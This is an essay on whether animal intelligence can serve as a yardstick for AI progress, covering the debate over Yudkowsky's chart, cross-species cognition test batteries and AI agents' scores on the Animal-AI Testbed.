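- **Uneven abilities.** A program may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to be human. He found it odd that the average should so often land within the human range.
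- **A wide human range.** People may be so far above other animals that there is a lot of room between a poor human performance and a brilliant one.

To illustrate the last idea, he imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, an AI that improved steadily would spend most of its time between the chimpanzee and Einstein.

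In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding uses chess ratings to argue that the range of human ability is wide. An early beginner is rated about 300 and the best human about 2,900, while estimates for a perfect player are around 3,600. The gap between a beginner and the champion is more than three times the gap between the champion and perfection, the reverse of what Yudkowsky's chart suggests. This is good evidence that people vary enormously at chess. But science may have no equivalent of perfect play, and the ratings can't show how far mice and chimpanzees are from us, because neither plays chess.

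Vinding also argues that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from language and knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, rather than from individual brains. If he is right, a model trained on human writing gets much of that knowledge at the start and may never pass through a noticeable chimpanzee stage.

### The argument over the chart in 2025

In 2025 a user of the social network X wrote that the chart had been "completely wrong". Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. He added that AI had still spent less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years, covering that distance so far, and that language models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1.

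In the online discussion, several people defended the chart. Some said its main point had always been how much room there is above Einstein, which slow progress below him can't refute. Yudkowsky replied that he had conceded only the point about how long it takes to get from one apparent human level to the other. Others argued that training on human text quickly brings a language model to the level of its average source, but that further progress is slow because brilliant text is scarce. They thought a different kind of AI might still cross the range quickly. One commenter thought that progress would count as nearly vertical on such a chart even if it took ten more years.

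A critic replied that people had once meant something much faster than five years. Alexander, for example, had described a "hard takeoff" as AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

The critics are right about speed, because language models have spent years at levels that they would have passed within a day in a one-day crossing. The dispute about distance is harder to settle, because the original chart had no units and the participants in the discussion had not agreed on a test for village-idiot level. Some doubted that AI had reached that level, since models could beat most people at short problems but still fail to do a whole job alone.

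### How much warning would a chimpanzee-level system give?

The table shows how much a forecast depends on the spacing of the scale, assuming that Einstein scores 100 and AI improves by 10 points every year. The first row uses a scale that Vinding describes in order to criticise it. The second uses Alexander's zoological IQ, halved so that Einstein scores 100. The third uses an invented scale that places all apes, including people, close together.

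| Spacing | Rodent | Chimpanzee | Average person | Einstein | From chimpanzee to Einstein | From average person to Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow human range | 30 | 60 | 98 | 100 | 4 years | 10 weeks |
| Wide human range | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 9 years | 5 years |
| Narrow ape range | 30 | 98 | 99.5 | 100 | 10 weeks | 18 days |

Although the speed is the same in every row, the warning from a chimpanzee-level system ranges from ten weeks to nine years. AI always reaches the chimpanzee milestone before the average-person one, and on the first scale the gap between them is large. Watching for animal-level AI could therefore be worthwhile even if the human range is narrow.

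In practice, a forecaster wouldn't know the speed either and would have to estimate it from earlier milestones, so the spacing would matter even more. If AI took three years to get from rodent to chimpanzee, reaching Einstein would take another 4 years on the first scale, 54 years on the second and about a month on the third.

Existing measurements don't show which scale is closest to the truth. Alexander tried the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger than the gap between chimpanzees and people if the scores are divided (a factor of five against three), but smaller if they are subtracted (2 points against 5). Brain size is also a crude guide to ability.

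Measuring AI progress against animals would require a single test that mice, chimpanzees, average people and Einstein could all take without any of them getting the lowest or highest possible score. The cylinder task is too easy for great apes, and only humans can play chess. The test's units would also have to mean the same thing along the whole scale, which depends partly on whether species lie on a single dimension. Nobody has such a test, so we can't use an AI's chimpanzee-level score to work out how long general AI will take.

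## Do species differ along one measurable dimension?

If species differed along one dimension, a species that beat another on one test would usually beat it on others. Psychologists have looked for this pattern by giving the same tests to many species. They have found rough rankings for some abilities, but the rankings change with the test and may partly reflect how the animals see, move and grow up.

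### Brain size and self-control

MacLean and colleagues compared self-control in 36 species by giving 567 animals the cylinder task, which uses a clear tube, and the A-not-B task, in which the food moves to a new hiding place. Of the traits they examined, absolute brain volume best predicted a species' score. Brain size relative to body mass predicted scores among primates but not across all 36 species, and social group size was a poor predictor.

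This result might support a single scale, because brain volume is one number that every species has, but 23 of the species were primates and only seven were birds. Some birds behave very flexibly despite their small brains, so birds are a good test of the link. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, using the original procedure with ten trials per animal. The table compares these birds' scores with some of the original ones.

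| Species | Correct trials | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Orangutan | 99.1% | 377.4 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Capuchin monkey | 95.9% | 66.6 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Grey wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7% | 2.9 |

A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's, but neither species made a mistake. Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. There were exceptions among mammals too, such as coyotes, which beat wolves by 18 points with two-thirds of the brain volume.

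Among the ten bird species in the two studies, those with larger brains still scored higher. Chappell (2016) wrote in *Bird brains* that the finding that birds matched primates with much larger brains reopened the debate about brain size and cognition. Brain volume can help rank species among birds or among primates and still be useless for ranking a raven against an ape.

Neuron counts don't fit the cylinder results well either. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, note that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. At that ratio, a raven has as many neurons as a primate with a 29 cm³ brain, which is less than half the size of a capuchin's. Parrots' brains are at least as large as those of crows and about as densely packed with neurons, so Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova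 and colleagues expected parrots to do as well as crows on the cylinder task. The parrots scored the 45% described earlier. Either neuron numbers don't predict self-control across these groups or the cylinder task measures it badly.

There is some evidence for the second explanation. In the original data, four of the seven bird species improved significantly over their ten trials, as if they were still learning what a transparent tube is. The ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows did not, and all of them had experience with transparent surfaces from a young age. Some of the difference between ravens and sparrows on this scale may therefore come from the birds' earlier experience rather than their species.

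Birds rank much lower on the A-not-B task. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyses the results by group and finds that only the anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes) chose correctly more often than chance. Lemurs and their relatives, rodents and birds did not. Among mammals, the link between brain size and self-control was also significant only in the anthropoids.

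Kabadayi and colleagues had left this task out because they distrusted it. Each animal had a single test trial, so a species' score is the share of its members that chose correctly. With eight animals, one choice changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. The experimenters never put food in the middle one of the three containers, yet they counted an animal that searched there as failing to suppress a habit it had never formed. Nine species couldn't take the test. With such weak data, the disagreement between the two tasks doesn't show that species have two separate kinds of self-control, but it does mean that there is no agreed ranking of species even for this one ability.

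### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

Two tests of self-control can't show whether species differ in one way or in several. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, built a much broader set of 16 tasks, the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Ten tasks cover space, quantities and causes in the physical world. In one, the experimenter shakes a cup so that the food inside rattles, and the subject has to choose between that cup and a silent one. The other six cover the social world, testing whether a subject can learn from a demonstration, exchange signals with the experimenter, and tell where a person is looking or what they are trying to do.

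The subjects were 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries and a care centre, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each took the whole battery, which lasted three to five hours over several days.

Herrmann and colleagues wanted to distinguish between two explanations of human intelligence. If people have more general intelligence than apes, with better memory and faster learning, then children should outperform apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. The alternative, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that young children are especially good at learning from other people, and that most other human abilities develop from this ability. In that case, children who can't yet read or count much should outperform apes only on the social tasks.

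| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | 33–36% |

Species accounted for about 14% of the variation in physical scores and about 72% of the variation in social scores. Chimpanzees and orangutans differed only on the physical tasks, while chimpanzees and children differed only on the social tasks, a pattern that is hard to explain if species differ along a single dimension.

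The averages still allow a ranking. Children are level or ahead in both columns, and chimpanzees are at least level with orangutans in both, so any positive weights for the two columns give the same order. The ranking does not hold on every task. Chimpanzees beat the children at following food when its container changed places, at adding up hidden quantities, and at using a stick to pull in a reward. The children beat the chimpanzees at following a reward that moved out of sight and at judging causes before acting. A test designer could therefore rank either species higher by choosing among these tasks.

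The percentages are also less informative than they look, as Herrmann and colleagues warn, because a subject that guesses gets 50% with two cups and 33% with three. A common correction is:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for guessing, a score of 68% becomes 36% if every task has two options and 52% if every task has three. The battery mixes both kinds, along with tasks that nobody can pass by guessing. Comparing species on the same tasks is reasonable, but the children's 74% on social tasks doesn't mean they were better at those than at the physical ones.

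Another possible objection is that the experimenter was always human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to learn from a member of another species. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The gap is good evidence that young children are much better than apes at learning from and communicating with people. The battery doesn't test how much of the gap would remain if chimpanzees could learn from other chimpanzees.

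### The same battery with monkeys, ravens and parrots

According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species, from bonobos to mouse lemurs. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer tested 18 macaques and baboons for *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) and were surprised that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of the great apes. Chimpanzees did better than macaques only on spatial tasks and tool use.

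This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the battery as a scale of progress. Perhaps monkeys and apes are about equal at most of these tasks, as Macphail would have expected, or perhaps they differ in ways that a few trials with cups can't detect. Either way, a score that matches a chimpanzee's may also match a macaque's.

Pika and colleagues adapted the battery for ravens. They raised eight birds by hand and tested them at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, although one raven stopped taking part after the first round. The ravens' scores were similar to the apes' original scores on quantities and on reading the experimenter's intentions, slightly lower on causes and communication, and clearly lower on space. Their scores barely changed between 4 and 16 months. Pika and colleagues conclude that ravens' abilities develop very early, but the scores could also have stayed flat because the test was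 too coarse to register improvement.

Their claim that ravens are "on par" with apes outside spatial tasks also needs care, because estimates from eight birds are imprecise. On the causal tasks, a chimpanzee's odds of success (its ratio of right to wrong answers) were an estimated 1.45 times a raven's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 2.5. That range includes both a small advantage for ravens and a large one for chimpanzees, so "no clear difference" is a safer summary than "the same". On the spatial tasks, the chimpanzees' odds were about 4.5 times the ravens', a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

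The spatial result is also strange because ravens scored worst on finding hidden food, a skill they depend on. They hide food and raid each other's stores, and in other experiments they follow hidden objects through difficult displacements. Pika and colleagues call the low scores surprising. The results suggest that something about how these tasks test the skill doesn't suit ravens.

Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues (2019), in *Primate cognition test battery in parrots*, tested four parrot species, and all of them performed at chance level throughout. Yet on all but one of the scales, the parrots did not score significantly worse than the primates tested before them. If most of a test can't distinguish apes from subjects that may have been guessing, it is a poor way to rank the two. Krasheninnikova and colleagues doubt whether the battery suits parrots, and they leave open whether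 the scores reflect the birds' abilities or the demands of the tasks.

### General factors within a species

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this early in the twentieth century and explained it with a general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for part of the performance on many tests. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that this factor accounts for about half of the variation in people, and that test batteries for mice and some birds give a similar factor. They chose pigeons for their own battery because researchers often give pigeons and primates similar tasks.

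*Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* reports one factor that accounted for 46.8% of the variation in bees' performance with visual stimuli and another that accounted for 52.3% with smells. Those figures are close to the human one, but they don't show that bees are about as intelligent as people. A general factor describes how individuals in a group differ from one another, not how much ability the group has. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues likewise argue that the factor is a feature of the population tested and doesn't measure how general any individual is.

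Nor does a general factor within each species imply one that ranks species. Here are two invented species with three members each:

| | Remembering places | Using tools |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Species B | 10, 20, 30 | 70, 80, 90 |

Each cell gives the scores of the same three individuals in the same order. Within each species, memory and tool use correlate perfectly, so the animal with the best memory is also the best tool user. But the species with the better memory is much worse with tools. A psychologist who studied only species A would find a strong general factor and could easily expect species B to fall somewhere on the same line.

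Real populations could show this pattern because individuals within a species vary for different reasons than species do. An animal that was ill when young, or is nervous in the test room, may do worse than its siblings at everything. Species differ because of millions of years of selection in different habitats, which can improve one ability without changing another.

Chimpanzees may be a real example of the mismatch. The battery's biggest difference between species was between children and apes on the social tasks. If abilities divided the same way among individuals, a chimpanzee good at one social task would tend to be good at the others. Pika and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of the original data from chimpanzees and children that found a separate spatial factor, but no such split between social and physical abilities. *A Modular Mind?* adds that a single factor couldn't account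 for the differences among the chimpanzees, and that no general factor explained the differences between species in the study of macaques and baboons either.

The evidence for general factors within species is uneven. In *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues tested up to 187 pheasants on four colour tasks. They found a factor that all four tasks shared, but most of the correlations between tasks were weak, even though the tasks were nearly the same. In three earlier studies they review, 26 of the 45 correlations between tasks were below 0.25, the level at which one task accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

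Weak correlations can still produce an impressive factor. If every pair of k tasks has the same correlation r, the first component in a standard analysis accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The share of variance explained by the first principal component can never be less than one divided by the number of tasks, so four uncorrelated tasks give 25%. If every pair of those tasks has a correlation of 0.25, the share rises to 44%. With ten tasks, the same correlation gives only 33%. Percentages from short and long batteries therefore can't be compared directly. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), a meta-analysis, warns that using these methods incorrectly can lead researchers to spurious conclusions.

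### Body, senses and motivation

A comparison between species also requires measurement invariance, meaning that animals with the same ability should have the same chance of success whatever their species. Suppose a chimpanzee and a raven both have a tracking ability of 2, and their chance of success is σ(ability − demand), as in the earlier discussion of capability profiles. If the task places a demand of 0 on the chimpanzee, it succeeds 88% of the time. If the raven finds a human hand harder to follow, so that its demand is 1.5, it succeeds 62% of the time. A researcher who assumed that the demands were equal would mistake this 26-point gap for a difference in ability.

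Some changes to the test are unavoidable because species have different bodies. Apes can choose a cup by pointing or poking a finger through a hole, while Pika and colleagues counted a choice when a raven pecked at an object or pointed its beak through the wire mesh. Their version also left out pulling in food with a stick, although chimpanzees had done especially well at it. Every such change makes the test fairer to the new species but slightly less like the one given to earlier species.

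Differences in the senses also make species hard to compare. An ape that follows a person's gaze upwards turns its face up. A raven may do the same or tilt its head so that one eye points up, so the experimenters had to accept either movement. Gaze following is classed as "theory of mind" in the battery, but Pika and colleagues caution that it is at most a first step towards understanding what someone else knows. Two species could both look up, one by reflex and the other because it wonders what the person has seen.

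Macphail pointed out that motivation is even harder to equalise. The ravens worked for peanuts, dog treats and pork rind that they got only during tests, while the children had a parent in the room. A raven that wouldn't choose went back to its group and tried again the next day.

In *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, Zentall (2021) treats these problems as a challenge to find the conditions under which an ability appears. In the cases he reviews, pigeons either show the ability being tested or show the same biases as people. These results are a reason for caution in interpreting low scores, but they can't show that all species would be equal under ideal conditions, because nobody can tell when conditions are ideal.

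Upbringing also affects performance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, captive great apes develop skills, such as pointing, that their wild relatives don't show. A chimpanzee score therefore describes chimpanzees with a particular history. This applies to the sanctuary apes in the original battery, and even more to eight ravens raised by the people who tested them.

Researchers can check for invariance by comparing which items each species finds hard. If a set of tasks measures one ability and places the same demands on every species, the species with more of that ability should score higher on every task, apart from chance. The spatial tasks in the battery fail this check because children scored higher on one and chimpanzees on another, a reversal that an average score would hide. Either "space" covers several abilities, or the tasks place different demands on the two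 species.

### Two fast crows

In October 2026, a team led by the neurobiologist Andreas Nieder at the University of Tübingen reported that crows can make a simple visual decision about twice as fast as primates, including humans. In the task, as Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026) describes it, a crow watched white dots on a black screen. Some of the dots moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. The crow earned a mealworm for tapping the symbol for the overall direction. The crows were right almost every time when the direction was obvious, and on 56 to 57% of trials, a little better than guessing, when only 3% of the dots moved together. They took 235 milliseconds on average.

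The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026) points out that crows and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and that crows lack the layered neocortex of mammals. Crows nevertheless make visual decisions faster than people do, so a scale of minds based on that speed would rank them above people.

Speed alone is a poor measure of ability. The crows' choices fitted a model in which evidence builds up in the brain until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. An animal with a lower threshold answers sooner but makes more mistakes. In a simple version of this model, halving the threshold can cut the average decision time by 60% while accuracy falls from 98% to 88%. A fair comparison between species therefore has to match accuracy on equally difficult displays. The crows stayed accurate even when they responded quickly, so a lower threshold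 probably doesn't fully explain their speed. Some of it may come from the shorter path between a crow's eyes, brain and beak.

The sample was two crows, which is enough to show that a crow can do this. Recordings from 248 of their nerve cells also provide a good deal of evidence about how. But two birds are too few to estimate how fast crows usually are or how much they vary.

### Small samples and few repeats

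A sample of two animals is small even for this field, but samples of five or eight ravens are not unusual. If 30% of all ravens would fail the cylinder task, someone who tested five at random would still have a 17% chance of finding only ravens that pass (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). More trials per bird would give a better estimate for those five ravens but no information about the rest. MacLean and colleagues tested a large number of animals in total, but the average was about 16 per species.

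Searches for a general factor need even larger samples, but van Horik and colleagues note that these studies typically use fewer than 20 animals. If 20 animals show a correlation of 0.25 between two tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the true correlation might be slightly negative or fairly strong. With 187 animals, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.4.

Farrar and Ostojić have criticised comparative cognition for small samples and weak replication. Multi-site projects such as ManyPrimates pool animals from many institutions to get larger samples, which also shows how much results depend on the site. The finding about children and apes has held up better than most. It came from more than 100 children and more than 100 chimpanzees, and a later comparison with bonobos gave similar results.

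### What an AI benchmark could take from the animals

The best-supported rankings of species are for particular abilities. Young children outperform great apes at learning from and communicating with people, and chimpanzees outperform orangutans on the battery's spatial and causal tasks. Chimpanzees also beat ravens on the spatial tasks, though this may reflect the tasks more than the ravens' abilities. A benchmark designer could use any of these results as reference scores if the AI system were given the same items with the same chance level, and if the benchmark reported the variation among individual animals alongside the average.

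Even then, matching a species' score would often mean little. An AI agent that got 95% on the cylinder task would fall between jackdaws and gorillas, level with coyotes and just below capuchin monkeys. Calling it "gorilla-level" would describe its score accurately but imply much that the score isn't evidence for.

No overall score has been validated. To validate one, researchers would have to show that the tasks place the same demands on each species, that species keep roughly the same order when different tasks go into the total, and that the total predicts how well a species does on problems outside the battery. The existing data are evidence against the second condition. An AI developer could still average the 16 tasks and announce that a system had passed the chimpanzee, but chimpanzees and macaques score about the same on most of those tasks.

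## How AI agents have scored in the Animal-AI environment

The researchers who called animal-level intelligence a stepping stone released the Animal-AI environment in 2019 to test for it. The environment is a simulated arena where an agent looks for food, and the Animal-AI Testbed is a set of 900 tests in it. Competition entries, schoolchildren, newer learning algorithms and language models have all attempted some of these tests. The children did best overall, and the AI systems did well only on the easier tests. Some of the AI systems' failures came from trouble with seeing and steering, so a low score is often weak evidence that a system lacks the ability a test is named after.

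### The arena and the scoring

The arena is 40 by 40 units. The agent is a simulated ball one unit wide. It sees the arena as pixels and turns six degrees at a time. Researchers add walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks, and a physics simulator models gravity, friction and collisions.

Food comes as coloured balls. Touching a green or yellow ball earns points, and touching a green one also ends the run. Touching a red ball or a patch of red floor, which the researchers call lava, loses points and ends the run.

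These rules let a designer stage an animal experiment without an experimenter present. To test delayed gratification, the designer places a green ball within easy reach while a yellow one rolls slowly down a ramp. An agent that grabs the green ball at once never gets the yellow one. To force a choice, the designer starts the agent on a raised platform that it can't climb back onto after dropping off, so it has to commit to one side.

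The agent starts each run with zero points and loses a little at every step, for a total of one point if it uses the full time limit. If the limit is 500 steps and the agent takes 200 steps to reach food worth one point, it finishes with 1 − 200/500 = 0.6. It passes if its final score is above the threshold for that test. Crosby and colleagues generally set the threshold so that an agent passes if it collects as much food as possible within the time limit. A pass mark is simple, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that was heading the right way too slowly from one that was wandering about.

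The Testbed has 300 tasks, each in three variants that change such things as the agent's starting position or the size of the food. The competition report sorts them into 12 categories. Later papers use ten levels of 90 tests each, which get roughly harder:

1. Food retrieval in an open arena
2. Preferences between rewards
3. Obstacles, including detours
4. Avoidance of lava and other hazards
5. Spatial reasoning
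6. Generalisation, with earlier tasks in unfamiliar colours and shapes
7. Internal modelling, where the lights go out for part of the run
8. Object permanence and working memory
9. Numerosity, or choosing the larger amount of food
10. Causal reasoning, which mostly means using tools

### A tool-use task from start to finish

Psychologists often test tool use by putting food out of reach and giving the animal a string or hook to pull it in. The Testbed has its own version, which Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, describe. A green ball lies in a red zone that the agent can't enter without ending the run. A large block shaped like a hook can drag the ball out. A successful run goes like this:

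1. The agent sees the ball and holds back from driving straight at it.
2. It finds the part of the block that it can reach safely.
3. It pushes that part in the direction that will bring the ball out. The agent has no way to pull, so it must either turn its back on the food and push, or reverse into the block while watching the ball.
4. It keeps going until the ball is clear of the red zone.
5. It goes to the ball and touches it before time runs out.

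An agent that managed all this on its first encounter would be impressive, but a failure is much harder to interpret. The agent may not understand what the hook is for, or it may be unable to reverse in a straight line, or it may lose track of the scene because the hook is too big to see all at once. An animal pulling a string also sees the food come closer with each tug, but the virtual task doesn't reliably give that feedback, because the ball moves while the agent is facing away or backing up.

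Another tool-use task copies the trap-tube test given to rooks. The agent can push either of two blocks, only one of which knocks the ball into the red zone. Here, too, researchers can learn from the agent's choice of block only if the agent can steer well.

### The 2019 competition

Sixty teams spent four months training agents for the Animal-AI Olympics. They could build any practice arenas they liked from the objects used in the tests, but the organisers kept the tests secret and gave only limited information about them. A team that submitted an agent to the private server learned only how many tests the agent had passed.

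Most teams trained neural networks by reinforcement learning. Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr, which combined a network for processing images with one that retains information over time. He designed practice arenas by hand, watched how the agent behaved, and adjusted the training to fix what went wrong. He also gave the agent a small reward for moving upwards so it would seek out ramps.

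To put the scores in context, Crosby and colleagues wrote a simple agent by hand that doesn't learn. It adds up the food-coloured and danger-coloured pixels on the left and right of its view, then steers towards food and away from danger. The table compares it with the entrants that had higher total scores. The best score in each row may come from a different entrant.

| Category | Tests | Hand-coded agent | Average entrant | Best entrant |
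|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Y-mazes | 69 | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Detours | 45 | 0.0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 32.1% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
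| Numerosity | 90 | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Changed appearances | 90 | 26.7% | 35.0% | 54.4% |
| Lights out | 90 | 28.9% | 40.5% | 57.8% |

If each category is weighted by its number of tests, the hand-coded agent passed about 28% of the Testbed and the average entrant in this group passed about 35%. An agent with the best score in every row would have passed only about 49%. A program can score 28% overall by driving towards the right colour, so that score need not indicate even the beginnings of animal intelligence.

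The hand-coded agent's zeros in the third column suggest that the detour, spatial elimination and object permanence tests work as intended, since an agent that only heads for visible food shouldn't be able to pass them. (Spatial elimination means working out where food must be by ruling out the places where it can't be.) The numerosity tests look weaker. An agent can pass some of them without anything like counting, because steering towards the side with more food-coloured pixels will often lead to the bigger pile. The average entrant did no better than the hand-coded agent on these tests.

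Low scores can also mislead, as the gravity tests show. These tests come from experiments in which an animal watches food fall and has to predict where it will end up. The average entrant did worse than the hand-coded agent, and the best entrant beat it by a single test, 12 passes to 11. When Crosby and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour, they found that many failed to recognise food in the top half of their view. Their developers had presumably trained them mostly with food on the ground, so they had learned to chase green patches low in the picture. The hand-coded agent didn't have this problem because it compares left with right and ignores height. The entrants' low scores are therefore evidence about their vision and training, but don't show how well they would have predicted where the food would end up if they had noticed it.

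Tool use was the hardest category, and the best entrant passed 12 of its 126 tests. Except in the introductory tests and the mazes, even the leading agents didn't reliably pass all the variants of the same task. This suggests they may not have understood the tasks, since an agent that understood a detour would not usually fail because the food had moved slightly.

### Children on the same tests

Beyret and colleagues had guessed that humans would score close to 100% on the tests. This was reasonable, since the tests copy problems that animals and young children solve in laboratories, but a virtual copy can be harder than the original. To check the guess, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of the tasks into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. They chose four tasks at random from each level, leaving out any that wouldn't run well in a browser.

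The children watched a two-minute video about the rules, practised for as long as they wanted, and then played using the arrow keys. They had twice as long per task as the AI agents, because five adults in a pilot study had failed several tasks under the agents' time limits. Those adults said they were still learning the game's controls and physics.

Of the 107 children who started, 59 finished all 40 tasks. Seven of them fell below a minimum standard on the four easiest tasks, perhaps because the game had crashed or glitched. The main analysis excludes them and covers the other 52, but later papers that reuse the data count all 59. The same standard removed 24 of the 54 AI agents with complete results, leaving 30. Because it removed a much larger share of agents than of children, it probably narrowed the published gap between children and AI.

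The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, food retrieval and preferences, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. At least six children passed each of the 40 tasks, so none was impossible, but the children's average score was below the average pass mark.

The children's age made little difference to their scores. Experience with video games seemed to matter more. The children fell into two loose groups by pattern of scores, and those who often played games with a joystick were more likely to be in one of them. This casts some doubt on whether the tests measure common sense about objects, because a ten-year-old knows more about the physical world than a six-year-old, and a good measure would probably show it. However, with only seven six-year-olds and ten ten-year-olds,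 the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

The hook tasks are the clearest sign that the virtual versions are harder. Children did badly on both. In a 1978 study that Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues cite, human infants solved string-pulling problems with real objects at about 42 weeks, and gorilla infants at about 26 weeks. Since eight-year-olds already know how to pull things towards them, the failures must come from something about the game, such as the size of the hook or the lack of a pulling action. An AI agent's failure on the same task could have the same cause.

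Other comparisons are more informative because the children had little trouble. In one task the agent sees food through a transparent barrier and has to go round it to reach the food. Trrrrr and ironbar, the competition's top two agents, crashed into the barrier and kept pushing forwards, much like an animal that fails the cylinder task. Many agents also lost points when the designers changed the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling, which should make no difference to fetching food.

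Small changes in layout also affected whether agents passed. Trrrrr passed one version of a task with a Y-shaped fence obstacle and failed another that differed only in which side the agent and the food were on. Of two delayed gratification tasks, ironbar passed only the first and Trrrrr passed only the second, in which the lights went out. An agent with a general ability to wait for a better reward should have done reasonably well on both, so Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues suspect that each pass depended on the details of the arena.

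Trrrrr's reward for moving upwards also hurt its performance in one object permanence task, where it circled on a large ramp instead of searching for food that had dropped into a hole. Rewarding a habit that helps with some tests may distract an agent on others.

The agents beat the average child at simple searches, and the top two also did better on some tasks where the lights went out. The second result may not reflect a good internal model of the arena, because the agents received their own speed directly as numbers, while the children had to read it off a display in the dark under time pressure.

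The children's scores fell fairly steadily from level 1 to level 10, with a rank correlation of −0.82, where −1 would mean that every level was harder than the one before. For the 30 agents the correlation was −0.38, which could be due to chance with only ten levels. The agents scored especially poorly on levels 3 and 6, though level 6 only repeats earlier tasks with a different appearance. The order of the levels is therefore a fair guide to difficulty for children but not for these agents, so the level an agent has reached is not a reliable measure of its progress.

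One weakness of the study is that nobody supervised the children, so a parent or older sibling may have helped them. Such help doesn't explain the gap on detours and transparent barriers, which is too large and too consistent with the agents' visible behaviour. The children could also learn from one task to the next, which the agents could not, and the competition agents had practised in the environment far more than the children had.

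### Dreamer-v3 in the newest version

In a second paper, *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) describe the latest version of the arena and test Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and uses those predictions to choose actions. Dreamer-v3 had recently achieved the best results to date in the game Minecraft. They compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older and widely used method that doesn't learn to make such predictions.

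Dreamer-v3 did well on two new tasks that it could practise directly. In the foraging task, the agent has to collect ten pieces of food that drop from a tree. After a million steps of training, Dreamer-v3 did about as well as a hand-coded agent designed to be nearly optimal. In the other task, the agent must press a button to release food and then collect it. Dreamer-v3 learned this from practice on the full task, but PPO never did. Dreamer-v3 improved further when it began training right in front of the button and its starting point was moved back in stages, a method that animal trainers call shaping.

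For the Testbed, the researchers trained both algorithms for 25 million steps, starting with level 1 and adding the other levels in turn. They trained the agents on one of the three variants of each task, then tested them on all 900 tests, including the 300 used in training. This gave the agents a large advantage over the 2019 entrants, which had never seen any of the tests. The table shows where each agent would have finished in the competition.

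| Agent | Place out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Trrrrr (competition winner) | 1st |
| ironbar (runner-up) | 2nd |
| Dreamer-v3 | 25th |
| Hand-coded agent | 27th |
| Agent choosing moves at random | 60th |
| PPO | 61st |

Dreamer-v3 finished just ahead of a program with a few fixed rules, and PPO came 61st, behind an agent that moved at random. But the agents that came first and second, Trrrrr and ironbar, were customised versions of PPO, so the algorithm's rank depended on how developers adapted and trained it. Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps and ironbar for only 20 million, fewer than the PPO agent that came 61st, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference by itself. The developers' carefully designed practice arenas are a more likely reason.

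Progress in AI is hard to judge from the ranking. Dreamer-v3 is the newer and generally stronger algorithm, yet it finished far below agents from several years earlier. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues expect that more training and a better sequence of practice tasks would improve its score. If so, its 25th place reflects one training run and is weak evidence of what the algorithm could learn.

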